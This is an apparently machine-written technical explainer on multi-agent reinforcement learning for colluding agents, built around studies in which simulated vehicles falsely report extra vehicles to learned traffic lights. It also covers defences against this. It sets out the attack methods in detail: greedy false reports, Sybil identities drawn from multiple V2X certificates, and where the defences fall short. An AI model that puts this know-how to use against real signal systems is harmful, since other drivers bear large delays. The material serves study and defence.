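# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for colluding agents: coordination, competition for a shared resource and learning a hidden policy

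## The problem: several learners, one shared resource and a controller they cannot see

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. An agent can be any program that learns to make decisions, such as one that drives a car, sets a price or tunes a radio. Much of the field concerns teams that learn to work together or opponents that learn to beat each other. Colluding agents fall between the two, because they cooperate with each other to gain from a system outside the group, often at the expense of other people who use it.

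That system, the controller, may be a traffic light, the pricing rule of a ride-hailing platform or a market maker (a trader that continuously quotes prices for buying and selling). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is hidden because the group can watch the controller act, or feel the effects, but cannot read the rule. Security researchers call such a system a black box. A white box is a system whose inner workings an outsider can inspect, which for a neural network means its weights and gradients.

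A simulated road network will serve as the running illustration. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, let vehicles announce their presence to learned traffic lights by radio, and trained a small group of them to misreport themselves in order to cut the group's total travel time. The parties differ in what they see and what they want:

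| Party | Observes | Chooses | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (the traffic light) | Reports from nearby vehicles, true or false | Which directions get green | Smooth traffic for everyone |
| Colluder | The time, the junction ahead, and counts of all vehicles and of fellow colluders approaching it | How many vehicles to report itself as | Less waiting for the coalition |
| Other users | The road and the light | Their ordinary driving, with honest reports | Their own trips |

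The controller S follows a policy π_S and takes actions a_S. The coalition C consists of n colluders, and a_C stands for all their actions at one moment. The state s covers everything about the world that affects what happens next. The controller observes o(s, a_C), which depends on the colluders' actions as well as the state because their reports form part of its input. The shared resource is whatever the colluders need from the controller and cannot all have at once, such as green time at a junction.

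Such a group has to coordinate its members' actions, cope with their competition for the resource, and infer how the controller responds. The inference problem is easiest to see when the coalition has only one learner.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. It observes the state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

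The agent tries to maximise the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s under a particular policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

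Q-learning is the basis of all the value-based methods in Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps a table of guesses for Q and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α sets how far one experience moves the guess. Suppose a table entry is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best entry for the new state is 3. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.7, which gives 2.17. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the entries converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and α shrinks over time. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table.

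Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table. The policy is a network that outputs a probability for each action. After some experience, the algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions with better results than expected become more probable and the others less probable. Often a second network, the critic, estimates the expected result. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Qu and colleagues used for their vehicles, also limits how much one update can change the policy.

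### Folding the controller into the environment

Nothing in the Q-learning update mentions a controller. The coalition faces a world with another decision-maker in it, and yet a method built for a world without one can work. To see why, follow a single step. In state s the coalition takes the action a_C. The controller receives o(s, a_C) and picks a_S with probability π_S(a_S | o(s, a_C)). The world then moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a_C, a_S). Since the coalition does not choose a_S, what matters to it is the chance of reaching s′ by any route, and the ordinary rules of probability give that as a sum over everything the controller might do:

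P′(s′ | s, a_C) = Σ_{a_S} π_S(a_S | o(s, a_C)) · P(s′ | s, a_C, a_S)

The same averaging turns the reward into a function of s and a_C alone. As long as π_S stays fixed, so does P′, and the coalition faces an ordinary MDP in which the controller is part of the environment. Other road users with fixed policies can be averaged out in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the general case, in which fixing the policies of some agents in a multi-agent environment leaves an environment with fewer agents.

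As an invented example, suppose a car that reports itself honestly gets a green light in the next interval with probability 0.3, and one that reports itself as five vehicles gets it with probability 0.8. A car clears the junction nine times in ten on green and never on red. P′ is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the honest report and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the false one. A Q-learner learns to prefer the false report by counting successes. It does not separate the light's behaviour from the junction's, and it could not do so from these successes alone, because a light that turns green with probability 0.9 at a junction that cars clear 80 per cent of the time on green would also give 0.72.

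Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, applied this reduction to games between simulated robots. They fixed the policy of one robot, the victim, and used PPO to train an attacker that had no access to the victim's weights. They point out that the attacker has to learn even if it knows the rules of the game, because the transition probabilities depend on the victim's policy and are therefore unknown. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims. In a game where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the trained attacker won 86 per cent of episodes without ever standing up, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent.

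The reduction also applies to groups. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) froze every agent in their simulations except one party and trained that party as a team.

The formula assumes that the controller reacts only to its current observation. If it also uses past observations, its memory is part of the state, and the coalition cannot see that memory. The problem is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a good agent has to act on its history of observations and actions. The problem is also a POMDP if the coalition is uncertain about the controller's rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) treats the other agents' policies as a hidden variable in the state.

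### When the controller learns too

If the controller changes, with policy π_S,k after k updates, then each k has its own folded transition probabilities P′. Suppose the operator of the invented traffic light retrains it on data full of false reports, and the chance of green after a report of five vehicles drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The false report now succeeds with probability 0.18, compared with 0.27 for an honest report, but the colluder's table still contains the old value of 0.72 for the false report.

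This is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the rules of the environment stay the same, because another learner has updated its policy. The convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms assume that this does not happen, so they no longer hold. In principle, one could make the problem stationary again by adding the controller's weights and learning procedure to the state, but that state would be enormous and the coalition would observe almost none of it.

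How hard the controller is to learn depends largely on how often it changes. Gleave and colleagues justify their fixed victim by arguing that operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. Between updates, the coalition therefore faces an ordinary learning problem. The controller resembles the leader in what Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a Stackelberg game, who commits to a move first, and the coalition resembles the follower, who observes and responds. Retraining helped the victims in the robot games only against the attacker they retrained on. When Gleave and colleagues ran the attack again, it exposed a new weakness. Updating the controller therefore gains the defender time, and how much depends on how many trials the coalition needs to learn the new rule.

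If an opponent adapts, other agents can also steer how it does so. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during a repeated game and adjust to it, then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to exploit those adjustments and took the larger share of the reward. A controller that learns from its users' behaviour might be exploited in the same way, though the experiment involved two players in a simple game and no controller.

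### Learning what pays, or learning the rule

The folded problem allows two kinds of inference. In implicit inference, the coalition learns only which actions earn reward. Any information about π_S is mixed into its Q-values or network weights with everything else that affects reward. In explicit inference, the coalition builds a separate model of the controller and uses the model's predictions to choose actions. A model trained to imitate the controller's visible actions is called a surrogate. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses explicit inference against a fixed opponent. It trains a model to imitate the opponent and uses information from that model to train the attacker.

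If the controller is fixed and has no memory, and the coalition sees the full state, the best policy depends only on P′ and the folded reward. Even a perfect explicit model of π_S would then not raise the best attainable return. It could only shorten the search, for instance by letting the coalition practise against it. The case for a model is stronger when the coalition cannot observe something relevant. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies one such situation, where the other agents follow one of several fixed policies and the learner does not know which.

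The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), players had hidden goals, and learners that explicitly modeled the other player did better than learners that treated that player as part of the environment. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied when this advantage appears. In their experiment, two agents with limited vision compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. They compare the same learner with and without a map of where its opponent is probably heading.

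Some of the plain learner's training runs failed in three of four configurations that used one-step updates, while the learner with the map never collapsed. On the grid with scattered food, successful runs with the map earned at least 95 per cent of what two equal players would each get, against 77 to 88 per cent without it. The advantage disappeared on the grid where food was plentiful, and against an opponent that simply chased the learner and so had an obvious intention. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map after training, the benefit survived on the food-rich grid, so there the model had mostly helped the agent to learn rather than to make later decisions. The training labels came from a log of the true game state, which a coalition facing a real hidden controller may not have.

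### Coordination

Each colluder sees only its own surroundings and picks its own action, although we have so far treated the coalition as a single agent. If all the colluders receive the same reward and the controller is fixed, the problem is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, transition and observation probabilities that depend on everyone's actions, and one reward for the team. A solution gives each agent a policy that maps that agent's own history to an action.

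Splitting the information among the agents makes the problem far harder. Solving a finite MDP exactly takes time polynomial in its size, while solving a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. Amato calculates that four agents with four actions, five possible observations and histories of length ten have about 2.6 × 10^23,517,968 possible joint policies. No algorithm searches all of them, and practical methods look for good policies without proving that they are the best.

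The simplest method is independent learning, in which every colluder runs Q-learning for itself and treats its partners as part of the environment. The folding argument doesn't hold here because it requires the partners' policies to be fixed, and the partners are learning too. The colluders can therefore face a non-stationary problem even when the traffic light's policy is fixed. Independent Q-learning often works anyway, but nobody has established in general when it converges. Policy gradients have a stronger guarantee. If all agents update at the same time on the same shared experience, their separate updates add up to the update that a central learner would make, and the team reaches a local optimum.

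Colluders can fail to coordinate even when their Q-values are correct. Suppose two colluders do well if exactly one of them inflates its report, no matter which one. Each then values its two actions equally and cannot predict from its own Q-values which action its partner will choose.

Centralised training addresses these problems by giving the learning algorithm information from all agents. If control is also centralised, the team becomes a single agent whose number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. The most common compromise is to train centrally and act separately. A critic has access to all the information during training, but each agent then acts on its own observations. Parameter sharing is a variant that needs less computation, in which one network serves several agents and learns from all their experience. An index number in the input lets the agents behave differently.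 Agents can also communicate during operation. If messages were unlimited, instant and noiseless, agents should share all their observations, and the problem would no longer be decentralised. Real channels fall short of this, so agents may have to learn what to send, when and to whom.

With a shared reward, each agent also has to work out how much of the team's result it caused, a problem known as credit assignment. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes how, as a team grows, noise from the other agents' actions makes the effect of any single agent much harder to detect. As a rough example, suppose a good action saves one colluder 10 seconds, each colluder's waiting time varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and the reward is based on the average wait. For a lone colluder, the effect is half the size of the noise. With 25 colluders, the action moves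 the average by 0.4 seconds while the noise in the average is 4 seconds, so the effect is a tenth of the noise. The number of trials needed to detect the effect grows in proportion to the number of colluders.

One solution is to give each agent a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have had without that agent. Since nobody can rerun the traffic with one car missing, a method called COMA uses a learned critic to estimate a similar quantity. It takes the value of the team's actions and subtracts the average value over the actions this agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held constant.

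### Competition inside the coalition

A common reward removes conflicts of interest between colluders. When two of them reach a junction on crossing roads, one gets the green light and the other waits, and a reward based on the average wait makes both indifferent to which one waits. If each colluder instead learns from its own waiting time, waiting has to be worthwhile for the one that does it. The model is then a game, in which each agent has its own reward.

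A stable outcome in a game usually means a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be worse for every agent than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Murphy uses, two players who both cooperate get −1 each and two who both defect get −3 each. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since either player could do better by abandoning mutual cooperation.

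The game of Chicken is closer to a contest over green time. Two drivers head for each other, and each can stay on course or turn away. If both stay they get 0, and if both turn away they get 6 each. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other 2. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays and the other turns away. In the third, each stays with probability one third and earns about 4.67 on average. If a trusted device picks at random among the three outcomes without a crash and privately tells each driver what to do, neither gains by disobeying, and the average rises to 5. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Coalition members who can talk to each other have such a device, and can use it even if they are all selfish. But unless they pool their gains or play repeatedly, selfish members cannot sustain the outcome with the highest total, 6 each, because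 a driver who knows that the other will turn away prefers to stay on course.

### Formed on purpose, or not formed at all

The vehicles of Qu and colleagues are a coalition whose designers chose the members, gave them a common reward and connected them. Agents that each pursue their own reward can also end up jointly restraining themselves without agreement or communication, which is called tacit collusion. The textbook concern is that sellers will all keep prices high because each has learned that undercutting the others brings retaliation.

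Weis and colleagues demonstrate the underlying process in a simple setting, though their game does not include customers who could be overcharged. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds, and each was trained only on its own reward. Half of an agent's games were against another learner, and half were against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents were not told which opponent they faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues argue, and test in stages, that the varied opponents taught the agents to adapt during a game, that adaptable agents are open to extortion, and that two agents who try to extort each other push each other towards cooperation.

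Nobody had instructed the agents to cooperate, but their cooperation depended on how the researchers had set up training, including the mix of opponents they chose. When the researchers removed the simple opponents, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents fell back to mutual defection.

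## Vehicles that misreport themselves to a learned traffic light

Qu and colleagues gave all the vehicles in their simulation the same reward, so the vehicles did not have to discover cooperation for themselves. They could still get in each other's way at a junction, and they could not read the policies of the lights they were trying to influence. The training method, CollusionVeh (2021), is a useful early case because the experiment combines coordination, rivalry and a hidden policy, and includes the simplest possible lie as a comparison. The main findings of the journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2023), are that collusion greatly reduces the colluders' total travel time and that the effect shrinks as more vehicles collude.

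### The lights under attack

The lights run MA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic). *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on a simulated part of Monaco with 30 signalled junctions. Each light is a separate learning agent, because one agent controlling all 30 would have far too many joint actions to choose from. Every five seconds, each light picks a phase, which is a combination of red and green for the roads that meet at its junction. A change of phase begins with two seconds of yellow.

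In the Monaco network, a light observes the number of vehicles approaching within 50 metres on each incoming lane. It also receives its neighbours' counts, multiplied by 0.75, and the probabilities with which those neighbours last chose their phases. Part of its neural network keeps a short memory between decisions.

During training, the reward at each junction is the negative of its queue lengths, and each light also takes account of queues elsewhere. If r_j is the reward at junction j, and d(i, j) is the number of road links between junctions i and j, then light i learns from

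r̃_i = Σ_j 0.75^d(i,j) · r_j

The traffic light counts its own queues in full, those at the next junction at 75 per cent and those two junctions away at about 56 per cent. On honest data, the average delay at a junction was 23.5 seconds per vehicle, compared with 65.5 seconds for a simple rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

None of this training involves false counts. In the simulator, a large count leads to a long queue unless the light turns green, so the light learns this association, and a vehicle that inflates the count exploits it. Chu and colleagues note that the counts can come from induction loops, which are detectors buried in the road, and in that case a car has nothing to misreport. The attack requires a light that takes its counts from radio messages without verifying them.

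No car can observe a light's memory, so the coalition faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Neighbouring lights share counts, so a false report at one junction also reaches the lights around it at three-quarters strength.

### What a colluder observes, reports and learns from

Each colluder claims to be a whole number of vehicles from 0 to 10, which it chooses based on the time, the junction ahead, and the counts of approaching vehicles and colluders. An honest car reports 1. A report of 0 hides the car, which makes little sense for a driver acting alone but can help a colluder on a crossing road. The coalition can gain only through false reports, whereas coalitions of self-driving cars in other studies gain by choosing routes together.

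On a real road, a car could make such a claim by sending messages under several invented identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) describes a system that is vulnerable to this attack because its roadside unit counts vehicles by the messages it receives, including those from invented vehicles.

All colluders receive the same reward, which is the negative of the average waiting time they have added since the last step. If W_i(t) is the total time that colluder i has spent waiting up to step t, and there are n colluders, the reward is

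r_t = −(1/n) Σ_i [ W_i(t+1) − W_i(t) ]

If three colluders stand still for 5, 5 and 2 seconds during a step, the reward is −4. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards sum to the negative of the colluders' average total waiting time. The colluders therefore get frequent feedback on a goal they can fully measure only at the end of the trip. With discounting, early waiting counts slightly more than late waiting.

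The common reward gives each colluder an incentive to wait for the others, but makes credit assignment hard. In a coalition of 30, a car whose action adds ten seconds to its own wait lowers the reward by only a third of a second.

### The three modules

CollusionVeh consists of a road situation encoder, a vehicle interpreter and a communication mechanism. The encoder converts what a car observes about the traffic at a junction into a list of numbers that summarises it. All colluders use the same encoder network. This parameter sharing suits the task because the traffic at a junction is the same for every colluder that approaches it.

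For each car, the interpreter helps turn the shared summary into that car's own report. Colluders at the same junction may need to send different reports, since the best report can be 10 for one car and 1 for another.

The communication mechanism gives each colluder a message that averages information from neighbouring colluders. The number of neighbours changes as cars join and leave the road, but the average always has the same length, so it fits into a network with a fixed number of inputs. However, a colluder cannot tell from the average alone whether it has one neighbour or three, because three identical messages have the same average as one. The count of fellow colluders in its observation can provide this information.

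### Who gained and who paid

Qu and colleagues put 493 vehicles on the Monaco network and made 30 of them, about 6 per cent, colluders. They trained the coalition for about 3,000 episodes, repeated the experiment with five random seeds (numbers that determine the chance events in a run), and compared several versions of the coalition.

| Version | What each colluder reports | What the comparison tests |
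|---|---|---|
| Honest | One vehicle | What happens without any lies |
| Random | A number chosen by chance | Whether any false report will do |
| Greedy | Ten vehicles every time | What a lie achieves without learning |
| Ablated | A learned number, without part of the design | What the parts of the design contribute |
| Full | A learned number, with all three modules | What the complete method achieves |

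When the colluding vehicles reported honestly, they waited 15.33 seconds on average. The greedy rule cut this to 1.95 seconds and the full method to 1.15 seconds. Other drivers' average wait rose from 25.31 to 40.93 seconds. Qu and colleagues report this rise as 62.7 per cent in their text, but the figures in their table work out to 61.7 per cent.

Because the coalition is small, the averages understate how lopsided the result is. Multiplying them by the number of cars gives the totals for the full method:

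| Group | Cars | Average wait, honest | Average wait, full method | Change in total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders | 30 | 15.33 s | 1.15 s | −425 s |
| Other drivers | 463 | 25.31 s | 40.93 s | +7,232 s |
| Everyone | 493 | 24.70 s | 38.51 s | +6,807 s |

The colluders saved about seven minutes in total, while the other drivers lost two hours, or 17 seconds for every second saved. The attack therefore increases total waiting time rather than just shifting it from one group to another. When a light gives green to one car that reports itself as ten, it can hold up a long real queue to serve an almost empty road.

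The effect on other drivers varied between runs. With seed 42, they waited less than they did when every vehicle reported honestly. MA2C's timings are imperfect, so false reports may sometimes improve them by accident. The colluders' reward does not take other drivers into account, so training does not push the coalition to harm or spare them.

Niu (2024) used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train groups of vehicles to find false reports that delay traffic as much as possible. Several vehicles together caused 15 per cent more delay than a single one. The vehicles do not compete with each other for the green light, because the attack does not aim to shorten their own trips.

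### How much of the gain required learning

The greedy misreporting rule, which requires no training, saved each colluder 13.38 seconds of waiting, or 94 per cent of the 14.18 seconds saved by the full method. For travel time, the share was about 95 per cent. The full method took around 3,000 episodes of training to save the additional 0.8 seconds of waiting. With a single misreporting vehicle, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, likewise found that always reporting the maximum did as much damage as an attack based on a surrogate.

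In the seed-by-seed results of Qu and colleagues, the learned version's advantage over the greedy rule averages 0.77 seconds, which is less than the spread between seeds. However, the learned version won all five runs, which would happen only one time in 32 if each version had an even chance of winning each run. Learning therefore probably helped, but five runs are too few to establish by how much.

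The case for learning is also stronger when its gain is compared with the wait that remained under the greedy rule. The coalition already waited only 1.95 seconds under that rule, and the full method removed about two-fifths of that. Some of the rest may be unavoidable. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers the last 50 metres in about four and a half seconds, while an MA2C light decides only every five seconds and needs two seconds of yellow to change, so even a light that always favoured the colluders would sometimes turn green too late.

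The design of the lights may explain why the greedy rule did so well. In the Monaco settings of Chu and colleagues, the light divides each lane's count by five and caps the result at two, so ten vehicles in a lane give the same reading as fifty. If the lights under attack kept those settings, one colluder that claimed to be ten vehicles would push its lane to the maximum reading alone, and no other report could raise it further.

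Chu and colleagues also left waiting times out of the Monaco lights' observations and rewards, because this made the value function easier to learn. The lights therefore receive no data on how long the first car in a lane has been waiting, so an honest driver on a quiet road gains no priority from a long wait unless more cars join the queue.

The small gap between the greedy rule and the full method also limits what the ablations can show. If the method does worse without messages, then messages help that particular learner, but this does not show that colluders need to communicate, since the greedy cars exchange no messages and get nearly all the benefit. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* supports the same conclusion with another simulation, in which coordinated fake vehicles had a substantial impact even though their strategy was not optimal.

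### Two roads and one green light

The greedy rule has a weakness when colluders approach the same junction on crossing roads. Suppose a light gives green to the road with the larger reported total. Road 1 has one colluder and 15 honest cars, and road 2 has two colluders and two honest cars.

| Reports | Total on road 1 | Total on road 2 | Green | Colluders who wait | Honest cars that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
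| Everyone is honest | 16 | 4 | Road 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All colluders claim ten | 25 | 22 | Road 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The colluder on road 1 claims one, the others ten | 16 | 22 | Road 2 | 1 | 15 |

If all three colluders claim ten, the light makes the same choice as it would with honest reports. The coalition does better if the colluder on road 1 tells the truth, because two colluders then pass and one waits. Any claim of six or less from that car has the same effect, since 15 + 6 = 21 is still below 22.

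The improvement for the coalition is one fewer colluder waiting, but 13 more honest cars wait as a result. A coalition that coordinates well can therefore be worse for other drivers than one that lies indiscriminately.

The colluder on road 1 gives up its own green light. If each colluder were rewarded only for its own waiting time, the one on road 1 would claim ten, and the two on road 2 could not counter this because they already claim the maximum. All three claiming ten would then be a Nash equilibrium. It is not one under CollusionVeh's shared reward, because the colluder on road 1 can improve the coalition's average by claiming less.

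To hold back, the colluder on road 1 must also know that the two colluders on road 2 outnumber it and that their claims can beat the honest cars behind it. It must rely on both of them to claim enough. If one of them also holds back and claims one, road 2's total is only 13 and road 1 wins. The counts in each colluder's observation and the messages between colluders address this problem.

A real MA2C light does not simply compare totals. If its lane readings are capped at ten, two colluders who each claim ten in the same lane produce the same reading as one. The light then cannot favour the side with more colluders unless the lone colluder on the other side claims less than ten.

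Such conflicts may have been rare in the Monaco experiment, which had 30 colluders and 30 lights. Even if all the colluders had been on the road at once and evenly spread, there would have been only one for each light, though their routes may have brought some of them together more often. A coalition this sparse still gives the greedy rule few chances to fail, so a denser one would better test how much coordination helps.

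### Why members of a larger group gain less

Qu and colleagues found that each colluder gained less as the coalition grew. The obvious explanation is that colluders compete with each other for green time, which must happen once the coalition is large enough. If every car reported itself as ten, the honest totals of 16 and 4 in the example would become 160 and 40, and a light that compared totals would make the same choice as before. If the light also capped its readings, it could no longer tell long queues from short ones, and everyone would probably be worse off.

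However, the results for different group sizes, which come from a single seed, suggest another cause. Colluders still waited only about one second in most of the group sizes tested, and their waits should have risen if they had increasingly blocked one another. The larger change was in how long the same cars would have waited if they had been honest. That wait was shorter in the larger groups, so collusion had less waiting time to reduce.

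Suppose ten colluding cars each wait one second, when they would have waited 20 seconds if they had reported honestly. Each gains 19 seconds. Ten more cars then join, with easier routes on which they would have waited four seconds if they had reported honestly. The average honest wait falls to 12 seconds, so if all 20 cars now wait one second, the average gain falls to 11 seconds, even though no car has got in another's way. The coalition's total gain rises from 190 to 220 seconds.

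Measuring the effect of competition itself would require following the same cars while adding colluders around them, and repeating this over several seeds. Without such a test, the falling gain per member is weak evidence that colluders in large coalitions reduce each other's gains.

### Certificates

Qu and colleagues propose defending the lights with certificates, frequent retraining and anomaly detection. A certificate is a digital credential that lets a receiver check that a message comes from a registered device. If each car had only one valid certificate at a time, and the light counted certificates, a single car could not pose as ten cars.

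The leading American design for securing vehicle communications deliberately gives each car more than one identity. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* that vehicles broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second, so a permanent identity would make drivers easy to track. Each car therefore holds at least 20 certificates, all valid during the same week, and switches between them. An owner who broke into the car's communication unit could use them all at once, giving the car at least twice as many identities as CollusionVeh allows it to claim.

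Brecht and colleagues acknowledge this risk but accept it because storing enough certificates to avoid it would cost too much. An earlier trial used certificates that were valid one after another for five minutes each. This prevents a car from having several identities at once, but it requires 105,120 certificates a year. A car might need three years' supply because it cannot count on a regular connection, and more than 95 per cent of the certificates would expire while the car was parked.

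Their system instead relies on secure hardware to protect the keys and on revocation to deal with cheats. Cars report suspicious messages to a central authority, which can list a misbehaving device so that others reject all its certificates. Methods for identifying misbehaving devices were still under development. The risk assessment behind the design covered only warnings to drivers and excluded traffic management, where a false identity can directly get its owner a green light.

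*SECMACE* (2017) presents a stricter certificate system that, without relying on trusted hardware in the car, prevents a vehicle from obtaining several identities that are valid at the same time. This would block the lie in CollusionVeh if the light counted each identity as one vehicle.

Even then, a certificate only proves who sent a message. With cooperative perception, cars also report other vehicles their sensors detect, and a car with a single valid identity can invent those. In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Feng, Li and Zhu (2025) trained one fake vehicle to report invented vehicles, which raised the average delay by 62.5 per cent.

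### Retraining the lights

Frequent retraining is meant to change the hidden policy before the coalition has learned it. Qu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 episodes could take at least a year on real roads. For example, each episode in the Monaco scenario of Chu and colleagues simulates one hour of peak traffic. With two such hours every working day, 1,000 episodes would take about two years. Even on the lower estimate, the 3,000 episodes used to train CollusionVeh would take at least three years. An operator who retrained the lights every year would therefore change the policy before a coalition that had to learn on the road could finish training.

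Retraining does not help against the greedy rule, because a greedy coalition has nothing to relearn. It would hurt the coalition only if the new policy stopped giving more green time to roads with more reported vehicles, and a light that ignored demand would lose its advantage over a fixed timetable. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020) suggests a related defence, which is to add random noise to the signal timings so that an attacker builds a misleading surrogate. This makes the lights less efficient even when nobody attacks, and it too relies on the attacker needing to learn the control logic.

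The choice of training data matters more than how often the operator retrains the lights. Simulated traffic with only honest reports would teach them to trust the counts again. Traffic that includes false reports could teach them to discount suspicious ones, but only if the reward comes from sensors that the cars cannot falsify. If the reward instead relied on queue lengths taken from radio messages, the lights would learn to serve invented cars. Retraining may also protect only against known attacks. In the robot games of Gleave and colleagues, retrained victims resisted only the attacker they had trained against.

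Retraining can make the same controller more robust to unusual but real traffic. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) retrained MA2C on the Monaco network to cope with changing traffic demand, and the average queue length fell by 29 per cent, from 19.35 to 13.69. However, a road full of invented cars can produce the same counts as a busy road, and the right response to it is different.

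### Detecting false reports

Invented vehicles can be detected because they take up no space. A queuing car occupies about 7.5 metres, so 50 metres of a single lane can hold six or seven cars. Reports of ten stationary vehicles there would suggest that some of them do not exist. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks* (2017) combines several checks of this kind. They flag impossible overtaking, vehicles that do not respond to signals or choose their speed as drivers normally do, and positions that neighbouring vehicles do not confirm. In simulation, the combination correctly recognised the false data.

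The greedy rule should be the easiest to detect, because colluders who follow it always make the largest claim. A learned policy could be harder to detect. In the two-road example, the colluders on road 2 need to claim only 15 vehicles between them to beat an honest total of 16, and they could avoid lying when it would gain them little. CollusionVeh has no penalty for getting caught, so the experiment doesn't measure this advantage. Learning might gain the colluders much more than 0.8 seconds if a detector led to penalties for the greedy lie.

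Recent work also addresses what to do after a detector raises an alarm. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) aims to trace invented identities back to the vehicle that created them. *MDRC* (2026) reconstructs corrupted traffic readings before they reach the light, so the light can keep adapting to traffic during an attack. Its tests used an hour of measurements from real roadside sensors with half of the detector channels switched off, and a physical setup with a commercial signal controller. But missing channels are easier to handle than coordinated false reports, because the system knows which readings to replace.

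Lights can also check each other's data. In *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, a summary by the American transport research centre CCAT, the engineer Raphael Stern suggests that junctions share vehicle counts and look for inconsistencies. Cars that queue at one junction should have passed through another on the way, unless they started their trip in between. A coalition spread over several junctions would have to invent consistent journeys, which would require much closer coordination than claiming ten at every light.

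As a last resort, an operator can stop using the counts. Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, simulated four junctions in Minnesota and added false vehicles to the counts that learned lights received. Outside peak hours, the learned lights left fewer vehicles standing than a fixed timetable when the counts were accurate, but they performed worse as the number of false vehicles grew. The attack did not affect the timetable, which uses no counts. Stern and Kiani also point out that connected vehicles are not yet widely used, so models of such attacks depend on assumptions about how drivers and cities will adopt these vehicles.

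## How much knowledge of the controller is worth: one misreporting vehicle

The greedy cars in Monaco got most of the benefit of collusion without learning anything about the lights. But Qu and colleagues did not vary how much the cars could find out about the lights, so their work doesn't show how much better knowledge would help. Saleh and colleagues tested this with a single attacker. It has no other colluders to coordinate with or compete against for green time, so the only one of the three difficulties it faces is learning the hidden policy.

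### The junction and the attacker

The experiment simulates a real four-way junction in Cologne, with a road layout and traffic volume based on the city's own. The junction is one of the test scenarios that Ault and Sharon published in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, because earlier studies had mostly tested their traffic-light controllers on custom-made scenarios. It receives 2,015 vehicles an hour, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023).

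Saleh and colleagues trained a traffic light with PPO and then froze its policy. Every ten seconds, the light receives 16 numbers, the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes, and picks one of eight phases. With honest reports, the average wait was 5.3 seconds over eight runs with different seeds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable.

The attacker sees the four numbers for its own approach and the phase that the light selects. It can add fake vehicles to the two queues on its approach, but it cannot hide real vehicles or change the reports from other roads. In the main comparison, it can add up to ten vehicles per lane, or 20 in total, which is the number of real vehicles that arrive at the whole junction in 36 seconds.

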